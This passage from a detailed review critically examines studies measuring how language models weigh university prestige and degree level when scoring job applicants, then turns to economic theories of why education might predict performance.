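
Iso and colleagues used four schools of each type:

- Ivy League: Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia
- HBCUs: Howard, Spelman, Morehouse, North Carolina A&T
- Women's colleges: Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr, Mount Holyoke
- Lesser-known colleges: Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan, Southern Illinois

They estimated how school type affected the scores in each of 40 occupational groups, using ten resume-job pairs per group and a prompt that told the models to consider "educational background".

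School type affected Llama 3's scores in 8 of 40 occupations and Llama 3.1's in 16. For most of the models, the number fell in newer versions, so Iso and colleagues present Llama's increase as a warning that an update can bring bias back. They also found that school type affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did. They conclude that recent models have lost most of their bias about names but not their bias about education.

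These shares depend heavily on the rule for calling an occupation affected. The researchers fitted a regression with L1 regularisation, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/2n) × Σ(score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ|β|.

The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, and λ sets its strength. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated variables on the same scale, the method sets a coefficient to zero if its ordinary estimate is within λ of zero, and moves every other coefficient closer to zero by λ. Iso and colleagues counted an occupation as biased if any school coefficient was nonzero. They label the results "statistically significant" in a chart, but a nonzero coefficient under this method does not establish statistical significance, and they do not report λ.

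The penalty can also leave some noise in the estimates. School type has three coefficients, each comparing one type with the Ivy League. This table shows what would happen if the school had no effect in any occupation and the three estimates were independent.

| λ, in standard errors | One coefficient survives | At least one of three survives | Occupations flagged, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 68% | 27 |
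| 1.5 | 13% | 35% | 14 |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 5 |

With a fairly weak penalty, chance alone could flag as many occupations as Iso and colleagues found for Llama 3.1. The table also shows that gender is a poor comparison, because it has only one coefficient and noise therefore flags it less often. Several names in the test have the wrong gender label (Lucía Briseño Trejo is on the list of men and Benjamin Nyantakyi on the list of women), which would have diluted any real gender effect.

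Race is a better comparison because it also has three coefficients. For Llama 3.1, all nine average race coefficients that Iso and colleagues publish round to zero at four decimal places, while five of the six average school coefficients do not. Noise should have affected both. Llama 3.1 therefore probably responded to some of the schools, although one or two unusual names could be responsible, since there were four schools of each type.

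The doubling between versions, from 8 occupations to 16, is less certain. If the two models' results were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the statistical test.

### How large the effects were

Iso and colleagues also published average coefficients for groups of occupations. A positive coefficient means that graduates of women's colleges or HBCUs scored higher than Ivy League graduates, and a negative one means they scored lower. The first three columns of numbers group occupations by the sex of their workers, and the last three by whether White workers are overrepresented, proportionally represented or underrepresented.

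| Model | Women's colleges, mostly male jobs | Women's colleges, balanced jobs | Women's colleges, mostly female jobs | HBCUs, White over | HBCUs, White proportional | HBCUs, White under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.463 | 0.094 |
| Llama 2 | −0.046 | 0.027 | −0.059 | 0.070 | 0.138 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | −0.017 | −0.013 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.003 | −0.034 | −0.006 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.031 |
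| Mistral 0.1 | 0.014 | −0.022 | −0.113 | 0.199 | 0.294 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 0.2 | −0.191 | 0.177 | −0.070 | 0.043 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.089 | −0.102 | 0.187 | 0.125 | −0.004 |
| Yi | 0.139 | −0.009 | −0.054 | 0.058 | −0.279 | −0.019 |
| Yi-1.5 | −0.032 | −0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.029 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.011 | −0.018 | −0.009 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 |
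| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the large school coefficients come from models that were bad at the task. Iso and colleagues measured how often each model scored a good match above a poor one. Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral 0.1 and the first Yi model did so only about half the time, which is about as well as guessing. Their scores contained little information about the applicants, so their school coefficients may also be mostly noise. Some of the apparent decline in bias from older to newer models may therefore only reflect less random scoring.

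Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Yi-1.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o got the order right about 90% of the time. Their largest average coefficient is 0.034 points, as would result if about one resume in thirty lost one point. In the previous section's shortlist illustration, a cut-off that admits 10% of the favoured group would admit 9.5% of the other group if the gap were 0.034.

The effects don't consistently favour prestigious schools either. Llama 3.1 scored Ivy League graduates slightly above graduates of women's colleges but slightly below graduates of HBCUs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave women's colleges lower scores in all three groups of occupations, which Iso and colleagues describe as an implicit bias. The gap was at most 0.018 points, and implausible resumes that paired a man's name with a women's college could have caused it. The researchers used 80 names, half of them men's, and made 80 variants of each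 pair, but they don't explain how they assigned schools to names. If they spread the schools evenly, about half of the variants with a women's college had a man's name.

A more serious gap for anyone interested in prestige is that the table omits the lesser-known colleges, so it doesn't compare colleges like Columbia with colleges like Eastern Michigan. HBCUs and women's colleges are a poor substitute because they also suggest the applicant's race or sex, and Wellesley is itself very selective. The shares of affected occupations may include effects of the lesser-known colleges, but they don't show the size or direction of any effect.

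The averages could also hide larger effects in single occupations, because a gain of 0.2 points in one and a loss of 0.2 in another would cancel out. This is plausible for Llama 3.1 but unlikely for GPT-4o, whose zeros would require opposite effects to cancel exactly in five groups. But a zero here means only that the effect was small enough for the penalty to reduce it to zero. The models gave coarse, whole-number scores, and half of the resumes were poor matches that might have scored badly with any school.

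The study's claim that educational bias remains significant is therefore too strong for GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model it tested. In its tests, some models from 2023 and 2024 reacted slightly to the type of school, but the published figures do not show whether they favoured prestigious schools over obscure ones.

### How often a prestige swap reversed a decision

Basu and Chakraborty tested more recent models in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their method, ICE-Guard, presents a scenario twice with one detail changed and checks whether the decision flips. The scenarios cover ten areas, from criminal sentencing to customer service. In the hiring scenarios, the model decides whether to recommend the candidate for an interview.

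Prestige swaps flipped 10.9% of the hiring decisions (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 18.1%). Swaps of names and other demographic details flipped 2.7%. The noise baseline of about 5% comes from 300 pairs that differed by a synonym or punctuation mark.

The hiring figure rests on very little data. The full benchmark has 100 scenarios for each combination of area and type of swap, but each model answered only ten in this test. With 11 models, that makes about 110 pairs, so 10.9% is 12 flips. If the true rate were 5%, 12 or more flips would occur about 0.9% of the time. That is strong evidence for a single test, but Basu and Chakraborty measured 30 combinations. Hiring has the third-smallest p-value of the 30, and at about 0.009 it would not pass the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.005 for that position.

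The 110 pairs may not be independent either. If every model answered the same ten scenarios, one scenario with an unusually strong cue could have produced up to 11 of the 12 flips.

The baseline edits may not have been entirely harmless, since they flipped 5% of decisions while demographic swaps flipped only 2.2% on average across the ten areas. One of the synonym pairs was "significant" and "substantial", which can change how strong a piece of evidence sounds. The flip rate for prestige swaps was about 8 percentage points higher than for demographic swaps in hiring, and about 6 points higher than the 5% baseline.

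It is also unclear how many of the 12 flips involved a school. Basu and Chakraborty's category includes institutional affiliations, journal rankings and expert qualifications. They give "MIT" and "State University" as an example of a swap but do not print the hiring scenarios. In other areas, the prestige belongs to a source of information rather than the person under review. In one investment scenario, the same favourable rating comes first from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst and then from a retail investor's blog. A hiring swap could likewise have changed an applicant's university, a former employer or a referee's standing. Even a swap from MIT to "State University" replaces a real school with a generic label, which a model might treat as missing information.

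Basu and Chakraborty divide each scenario into relevant features, such as qualifications, and irrelevant ones, such as names and the source of a credential. They count any flip in the decision caused by an irrelevant feature as bias. With a degree from MIT, unlike a name, an employer would want to know whether it is relevant, but they assume that it isn't. The flip rate also ignores direction, so some of the 12 flips could have gone against the more prestigious credential.

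Results for individual models are available only for all ten areas together, with about 100 pairs per model and type of swap.

| Model | Prestige swaps that flipped the decision | Demographic swaps that flipped the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5 | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 2.0% |
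| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 4.0% |

Prestige swaps flipped more decisions than demographic swaps for ten of the 11 models. This is the most convincing result in the study because it doesn't depend on the baseline or on any one model. The models at the two ends of the table probably differ, since the 95% interval is 5.5% to 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% to 5.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The order of the models in between could easily be due to chance. These results don't rank the models on hiring, where each model answered only ten prestige pairs and flipped about once on average.

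Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy in which the model extracted a few facts from each scenario and a fixed program used them to make the decision. For hiring, the facts were years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role. No swap of any kind then flipped a hiring decision, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 1.1%. An employer who doesn't want the school's name to count could use the same approach. But a crude rule can also produce few flips because it ignores most changes, including relevant ones, and the researchers do not report whether the hiring decisions were good. The remedy also raised GPT-5.2's overall flip rate across the ten areas from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

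### Associating elite schools with success

Evidence that models associate certain universities with success is older and looks much more dramatic. In a 2024 study that Iso and colleagues cite, Rajesh Ranjan and Shailja Gupta had language models invent personas and compared the personas' education with that of real people on LinkedIn. Elite universities appeared in 72% of the personas and 9% of the LinkedIn profiles. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues asked three small open models to recommend universities to 360 simulated students. Across more than 25,000 recommendations, the models disproportionately favoured universities in the Global North.

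Neither study involved a hiring decision. When a model has to make up a university for a successful engineer, Stanford is an obvious answer. But the model may give the university no weight when it reads a resume that also lists the applicant's skills and experience.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether an association of this kind predicts decisions, using Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated among wealthy families in Santiago. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among levels of university prestige for a person with a given surname, and then among types of secondary school. They separately scored 192 invented profiles for jobs, academic places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed.

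The associations were often very strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 put 54 more. All eight models also put more points on high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for equally unfamiliar surnames without the elite connection, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

Surnames hardly affected the decisions. For five of the eight models, including those two, the difference between elite and common surnames was small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to pass. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations (p = 0.040), although its association was among the weakest.

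Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The results for Gemini and Claude are better evidence, because they show that a model can have a very strong association with almost no effect on its decisions. An earlier comparison of hundreds of trained models (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) also found no reliable link between associations inside a model and bias in its applications.

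However, the surname result doesn't show that models ignore schools. To favour an elite surname, a model would have to infer the applicant's background from the name and then infer ability from the background. When the resume lists the university, the first inference is unnecessary. Employers also often ask for education to be considered, which hardly any do for surnames.

In the peer-review audit by Howell and colleagues, which used the university itself as the cue, the model's associations and decisions both disfavoured less prestigious universities. When the model invented CVs, those for authors at less prestigious universities were weaker on all eight measures, including publications and citations. According to Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's summary, the audit found that affiliation was the main source of bias and that papers from low-prestige universities were clearly more likely to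 be rejected. Reviewing a scientific paper is different from screening a resume, but the result is a good reason to measure the effect of schools directly rather than infer it from surnames.

### Newer models and schools in other countries

Puutio and Lin's *First Come, First Hired?* (2025) appears to be a direct test of a hiring tool. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study put 2,000 simulated applications through ChatGPT and found a preference for elite education and an effect of the order in which the resumes appeared. Rozado mentions only the order effect. Neither summary gives the size of the education effect or names the schools, so they offer little more than a hint that ChatGPT responded to the schools.

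Published research on hiring also lags behind model releases. In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty ran the most recent test of prestige swaps in hiring on then-leading models. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache published a test comparing MIT with three other universities in August, but it used four small models. The surname study covers newer models than either but doesn't put a school on the resume.

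No published hiring audit appears to swap the names of Chinese, Indian or British universities. The closest studies vary something else or concern a different decision. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) varied the college tier of students in India and the United States, but it tested how models explain science and mathematics problems, not how they assess job applicants. Even among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the models gave simpler explanations to those from oppressed castes with low or middle incomes than to high-income students from privileged castes. The gap was about 0.9 school grades on one set of exam problems.

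Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK, and the Indian transcripts scored lower. The researchers had replaced school names with placeholders, so the names can't have caused the gap. Sentence complexity and range of vocabulary strongly influenced the scores, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for such features. The Indian participants were also students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older, so work experience may explain some of the difference. An auditor who wants to compare an Indian university with a British one should keep the wording of the resume the same, since both the school and the applicant's English may affect the scores.

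Data for a larger US test may already exist. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each job posting and gave each pair a school, a degree and a grade average. Both applicants in a pair attended the same school, so the published comparison doesn't measure the effect of school. But a researcher could compare acceptance rates among the four pairs for the same job to estimate whether the 14 models favored applicants from the more selective schools. This would work only if Gao and colleagues assigned schools to the pairs at random, and it would need many postings because the pairs also differ in work history.

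Audits meant to hold education constant can still vary it through other parts of the resume. Keita and colleagues added a sentence about affiliations to each resume to signal the applicant's background. For White applicants, this sentence mentioned a university alumni network and education at majority-population institutions, while other groups had different affiliations. The researchers warn that a difference between groups could come from the content of these sentences rather than from race.

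### Differences between occupations

There is not yet strong evidence that language models treat school names differently from one occupation to another. Only Iso and colleagues have tested schools across a wide range of occupations, and they used ten resumes for each, only five of which were good matches. They report how many occupations were affected and the averages for broad groups, but they do not rank the occupations.

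Ten resumes are too few for a ranking. Suppose that the effect of a school varies among resumes in the same occupation with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the invented figure from the previous section. The standard error of the difference between two occupations is then

0.4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.18 points.

An audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between occupations if the true difference were about 0.5 points, which is far larger than any average effect among the more capable models. With 100 resumes per occupation, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 points. Adding resumes helps in comparing occupations, even though it does little for the overall estimate when an audit has only a few schools. The same schools appear in every occupation, so anything that raises Columbia's scores in all of them cancels out when the auditor compares accountants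 with nurses.

The broad groups contain more resumes but have the same problem. Llama 3.1's average coefficient for women's colleges was −0.034 in balanced occupations and −0.003 in mostly male ones. If the three groups were about the same size, each had about 130 resumes, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 points on the same assumption, which is larger than the gap of 0.03. Mistral 0.2 had a much bigger gap, with −0.191 in mostly male occupations and 0.177 in balanced ones, but its coefficient was negative again in mostly female ones. It is hard to explain an effect that changes sign twice by anything about the jobs. The only other model with this pattern is Llama 2, which distinguished good matches from poor ones no better than guessing.

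Basu and Chakraborty do not break hiring down by occupation. Finance had the highest flip rate for prestige swaps of any area in their study, at 22.6%, but those scenarios asked whether to buy, hold or sell an investment, and the swap changed the source of the advice. They provide no evidence that models give more weight to the school when they screen applicants for jobs in finance. The hiring scenarios of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache all concern research scientists, a job for which the university may matter unusually much, so further tests are needed before extending their result to accountants or nurses.

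In field experiments, Deming and colleagues and Bloem both found that employers favored graduates of selective colleges mainly for better-paid business jobs. An auditor could test whether models do the same by choosing occupations across a range of salaries in advance and estimating how the education effect changes with pay. This would require estimating one coefficient for the whole audit instead of running 40 separate tests, so even a moderate number of resumes per occupation could give a useful answer.

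## What audits of degree level have found

Few audits have varied the degree instead of the school, and most of the evidence comes from two of them. In January 2026, Hoffmann and colleagues compared freelancers with master's degrees to those with bachelor's degrees. In October, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared applicants with and without a degree. Both found a small advantage for the higher level of education.

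### A master's or a bachelor's degree

Hoffmann and colleagues work at Malt, a European online marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They built profiles of full-stack developers (programmers who handle both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it) in France. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that Malt was already using, to estimate the chance that a client would hire each one. A score of 2.5 out of 10 meant a 25% chance.

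The profiles varied in degree, experience, programming tools, daily rate and reputation on the platform, among other attributes. The researchers report 10,800 profiles, each scored against 16 project briefs. The values they list would produce 21,600 combinations, so the study may not have used every one. The briefs specified particular tools, five years of experience and a rate of €400 a day, but no degree. The scores therefore show how much weight the model gave a degree when the client hadn't asked for one.

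| Change to the profile | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| A distantly related programming tool | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the brief requires on-site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Past employer in a different industry | −0.05 |

Having the lower degree counted against a freelancer about as much as having worked in a different industry, and having too little experience counted almost forty times as much. Human employers may care more about a master's, since those in the Belgian field experiment preferred applicants who had one. But those applicants had only just finished studying, whereas every Malt freelancer had at least a year of work experience.

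In the Malt results, the degree mattered less for freelancers with little experience. For a European man who matched the brief in every other respect, the penalty for having only a bachelor's was nearly 0.10 points. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.066 points smaller for bachelor's holders than for master's holders, so among freelancers with one year of experience, the degree penalty was only about 0.10 − 0.066 = 0.03 points. The penalty for wanting remote work was also 0.043 points smaller for bachelor's holders, enough to cancel the remaining degree penalty for inexperienced freelancers who wanted remote work. The penalty for skill mismatches, however, was about 0.015 points larger for bachelor's holders.

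Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model may be less strict with freelancers who have less education, to compensate for the gap. That is possible, but the model was also more lenient about low experience when the profile had a woman's name or an Arabic man's name, and those groups had almost no average penalty to compensate for. The leniency may therefore have little to do with degrees.

The degree penalty was also slightly larger for Arabic names (by 0.011 points) and slightly smaller for women's names (by 0.014 points). Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, but that claim is too strong for effects this small. In the earlier shortlist example, a gap of 0.014 points would lower a group's chance of reaching the shortlist from 10% to 9.8%.

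### Ranking and a second occupation

The researchers also gave Gemini random groups of three profiles to rank for the same brief. Skills became by far the most important attribute, education mattered somewhat more, and experience and reputation mattered less. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a bias too small to notice in scores may grow when a model has to compare people. Rozado's results support this concern, since he found a clear preference for women's names in forced choices but almost none in scores.

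But their evidence on education is weak, because they report each attribute's weight as a share of the total:

share = |coefficient| / sum of all |coefficients|.

An attribute's share can grow just because the effects of others shrink. Education's share is about 1.1% when calculated from each attribute's largest effect in the scoring test. If the effects of experience and reputation halved and nothing else changed, education's share would rise to 1.6%, although the degree would matter as much as before. The prompt printed for the ranking test also calls for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a ranking, which makes the test hard to repeat.

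Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a second occupation, people who write web pages designed to rank well in search engines. Skills counted for much more than they had for developers, but the overall pattern was similar, and the researchers report no notable change for education. The effect of names did change, with women's profiles now scoring significantly lower on average than European men's, and Arabic men's slightly higher. An effect that is negligible in one occupation can evidently appear in another, and two occupations are too few to rule out a larger effect of degrees elsewhere.

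The Malt study is good evidence that one model scored two adjacent degree levels nearly the same when profiles were detailed and no degree was requested. It is much weaker evidence about permanent jobs, where the employer has no platform ratings to go by, or about applicants with no degree. The school may also have affected the scores. The paper's sample profile lists a master's from INSA Lyon, a selective engineering school. If the bachelor's profiles named a different school, the 0.06-point difference would include some effect of prestige.

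### A degree or no degree

Chupilkin tested 18 models from 12 developers on a wider gap in education. The models rated applicants for operations manager at a logistics company from 0 to 100 on how strongly they would recommend a final interview. Every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, had managed 15 people, met every essential skill requirement and had received strong performance ratings for three years. The prompt also stated the applicant's age group, race, sex, citizenship and education, with two options for each. This gave 32 profiles, and each model rated each profile ten times, for 5,760 ratings in total.

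A degree raised the rating by an average of 2.13 points (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.85). The effect was positive for all 18 models and statistically significant for 16 of them. This is the strongest evidence so far that language models in general favour applicants with degrees, though the test used only one job and one prompt.

Some of the advantage graduates had in hiring may reflect a general tendency by the models to rate them higher, rather than a judgement of their suitability for the job. Chupilkin ran the same test on loan and flat rental applications, and a degree raised loan ratings by 1.54 points and rental ratings by 1.22. A landlord who already knows an applicant's income, credit score and rental history has little reason to care about a degree. These effects can't be subtracted from the hiring effect, because the hiring scores were much closer to the top of the scale.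 The rental effect was also less consistent, with only 12 of the 18 models favouring graduates.

The high hiring scores also limit the test. The average was 94.7, and 14% of the ratings were a perfect 100, so a degree had little room to raise them. A degree might help a borderline applicant more. All the groups averaged so high that an employer with a cut-off of 80 would probably have interviewed nearly everyone, so the test shows a preference but not that anyone would lose an interview because of it.

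The paper's title refers to its finding that White men without degrees received the lowest average hiring rating, 92.7. Black women with degrees received the highest, 3.66 points more. That gap is almost exactly the sum of the separate advantages for having a degree (2.13 points), being Black (1.14) and being a woman (0.37). Adding up these effects predicts a rating of 92.9 for White men without degrees, close to the actual 92.7, so there is little sign that the models rated the combination differently from what the separate effects would predict.

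A larger problem is that the prompt described the less educated applicant as having "less than an undergraduate degree". A real resume just wouldn't mention a degree, but this phrase draws attention to the lack of one. It also covers people who left school at 18, people with a two-year associate degree and people who dropped out of university in their final year, and a model might treat these three groups very differently. The applicants had equal experience, so the one with a degree had also spent more years in total studying and working.

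When a job description asks for a degree, models usually take it into account. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of resumes in which one applicant had more of the qualifications listed for the job. When the difference included an educational credential such as a bachelor's or a PhD, the models chose the better-qualified applicant 85% of the time on average, compared with 81% for soft skills such as curiosity. Some of these pairs differed in two or three qualifications, so the credential may not always have decided the choice.

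### Whether skills make up for a lower degree

The closest recent comparison with human recruiters is *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), a conjoint experiment, which varies several candidate attributes at once. In August and September 2025, the researchers showed pairs of invented resumes to 1,725 people with hiring experience in the UK and the US. Participants chose which candidate to interview for a job as a software engineer, graphic designer or office assistant. The researchers were mainly testing whether AI skills help applicants, but in some pairs one candidate also had less education than the other.

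The less educated candidates for engineering and design jobs typically had an associate degree instead of a bachelor's. Those for office assistant jobs had a high-school diploma and a vocational certificate instead. The job descriptions listed a degree as preferred but not required (a bachelor's for engineers and designers, an associate degree or higher for office assistants), so the less educated candidates could still meet the requirements. The researchers chose non-elite universities to keep prestige from influencing the result.

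In most of these pairs, the less educated candidate listed AI skills and the other did not. The table shows how much those skills multiplied the candidate's odds of an interview, which are the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen.

| Job | AI skills listed without a certificate | AI skills with a university certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Graphic designer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
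| Office assistant | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Suppose, hypothetically, that the less educated candidate would otherwise win 30% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise that to 52%, slightly better than even, while multiplying them by 1.5 would raise it only to 39%. AI skills can therefore plausibly make up for a lower degree in office and software jobs, but probably only partly in graphic design. Stephany and colleagues also found that recruiters for design jobs were much more likely to comment negatively on AI skills.

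For office assistants with less education, listing skills seems to have mattered more than certifying them. The researchers conclude that a university certificate was clearly better than self-reported skills, but their estimates don't support this. The two effects are 1.02 and 0.93 on the regression's scale, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance.

These hypothetical choices can't show whether people weigh degrees more heavily than language models do, because no model judged the same pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues outline a better comparison, in which recruiters would rate the Malt profiles and then receive recommendations of real freelancers based on their ratings. This would give recruiters a reason to answer honestly, and the effect of a degree would be measured on the same scale for people and the model.

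### Credentials that still lack a good test

No published audit appears to have isolated how an associate degree, a bachelor's from a community college, a coding bootcamp or a degree from a for-profit college affects a model's hiring judgment. These gaps are serious because human employers in field experiments penalised some for-profit and online degrees.

The closest thing to a test of online study is a resume in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI resume screening, for a human resources manager with an online bachelor's degree. Three experienced recruiters gave this resume an average score of 55, compared with 76 for a finance manager with a bachelor's and a master's. The two resumes differ in career, field and level of education, so comparing their scores, whether from recruiters or a model, can't isolate the effect of studying online.

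In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT's salary advice varied with a graduate's gender, university and major. They sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions available in 2024, asking what starting salary a new graduate should request or an employer should offer. Some of the universities were fictional or fraudulent, and the results for these were "wildly inconsistent" across cases and versions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will recognise a fraudulent university or treat an unknown one predictably. However, the study tested salary suggestions for people who already had an offer, not decisions about whom to interview.

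Foreign degrees have also received little attention. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache included only a few Latin American schools in their comparison of MIT with three other universities. Chupilkin varied citizenship and found that applicants from non-Western countries scored 0.20 points higher in hiring (0.03 to 0.38). The prompt did not include where they had studied, and a citizen of India may have a degree from London. To separate the effects of citizenship and a foreign degree, an auditor would have to vary the applicant's citizenship and the country of the degree independently.

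Too much education for a job could also count against an applicant, because an employer may expect an overqualified person to get bored or leave. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), the researchers told OpenAI's o3-mini to "check if a candidate is overqualified or underqualified" when choosing between two profiles, but they did not measure how this instruction affected applicants with higher degrees. At Malt, freelancers with nine years of experience scored 0.07 points higher than those with the five years requested, so the model did not penalise that much extra experience, though it might treat extra education differently.

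*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used degree levels from a certificate to a postdoctoral position, but its purpose was to test whether adding a candidate who should make no difference changes a model's choice between two others. As the title indicates, it can, which is a reason to score resumes separately when testing overqualification. An auditor could take a resume for an office assistant, add a master's in one version and a doctorate in another, and see whether the score falls as the degree level rises. Running the test with and without an instruction to consider overqualification would show whether any penalty came from the model or from the employer's prompt.

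## When a preference for a degree or school is justified

An education effect is too large if it exceeds the difference in job performance that an employer should expect. That difference can exist even when two resumes differ only in degree or school, because a resume records only part of what someone can do. If graduates of one school are stronger on average in ways that resumes leave out, the school's name helps predict those strengths.

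### Why education might predict performance

According to human capital theory, education makes people better at their jobs by teaching them skills. If so, the field of a degree should matter a great deal, and the degree itself should matter less once an applicant has proved the same skills another way. A partly completed degree should also have some value, although the German managers surveyed by Stans and colleagues penalised an unfinished master's.

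*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a degree can be informative even if college teaches nothing useful. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Getting an amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

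1. Studying up to y* raises a worker's pay by 1.
2. The less productive workers don't bother if y* is above 1.
3. The more productive workers study if y*/2 is below 1, so if y* is below 2.
4. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employers' belief turns out to be right.

A requirement of 1.1 would sort these workers as well as one of 1.9, so a degree requirement can predict performance accurately and still be much higher than the job needs. The signal also works only because productive workers can get an education more easily than others. If people from rich families had that advantage instead, a degree would indicate wealth. Kenneth Arrow proposed a related theory in the same year, in which colleges act as a filter by admitting only some people and graduating only some of those.

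Under both theories, a degree should count for less as an employer learns more about the applicant directly. An auditor who finds that degrees matter less for applicants with more experience therefore can't tell which theory is right. Comparing degrees in related and unrelated fields is a better test. If degrees are purely signals, a history degree could predict an analyst's performance about as well as an economics degree that was equally hard to earn.

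There is some evidence that graduates of selective colleges earn more mainly because of who is admitted, rather than what they are taught. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) compared students who had applied to and been accepted by similar colleges. Those who attended the more selective ones later earned about the same as those who didn't, except that students from low-income families earned more if they had gone to a selective college. The college's name can still be useful to an employer, because a recruiter doesn't know which other colleges accepted the applicant.

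### The benchmark

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging individuals partly by the average of a group they belong to. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the arithmetic for racial groups and a test score, and it applies equally to schools:

expected ability = r × x + (1 − r) × school average.

Here x is the evidence from the rest of the resume, on the same scale as ability, and r is the reliability of that evidence. Reliability is the share of the variation in x that reflects real differences in ability:

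r = Var(ability) / [Var(ability) + Var(error)].

If r is 1, the employer can learn everything from the resume, so the school drops out of the formula. The employer can use only the school's average if r is 0.

Suppose graduates of one group of schools average 0.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and graduates of another group average 0.2 below it. An applicant from each group has a resume that puts them 0.6 above the mean, and r is 0.75.

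- First applicant: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50
- Second applicant: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.40

The justified gap is 0.10 for any pair of equal resumes, because it always equals (1 − r) times the difference between the averages. The gap exists because resumes contain errors, and a resume 0.6 above the mean is more likely to overstate the applicant's ability at the second group of schools, where it is further from the average.

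| Reliability of the other evidence | Justified gap if school averages differ by 0.4 | Justified gap if they differ by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A language model's scores are in points, so the auditor has to convert them to standard deviations of performance before using the benchmark. The employer's records can help if they show how much performance rises with each point of score among employees from the same school. If it rises by 0.25 standard deviations, the one-point gap between the two versions of Dana Mills's resume implies a performance difference of 0.25 standard deviations. If the benchmark allows a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, 0.4 of that point is justified and 0.6 is excess.

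By this standard, a model can also give schools too little weight. Several of the more capable models tested by Iso and colleagues may have done so, since their average school effects were close to zero.

An auditor who doesn't know the school averages can still check whether the gap shrinks as the other evidence improves. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 should halve the gap. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found a smaller advantage for MIT among candidates with a *Nature* paper. That difference is in the expected direction, though high scores may partly explain it.

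### How well education predicts performance

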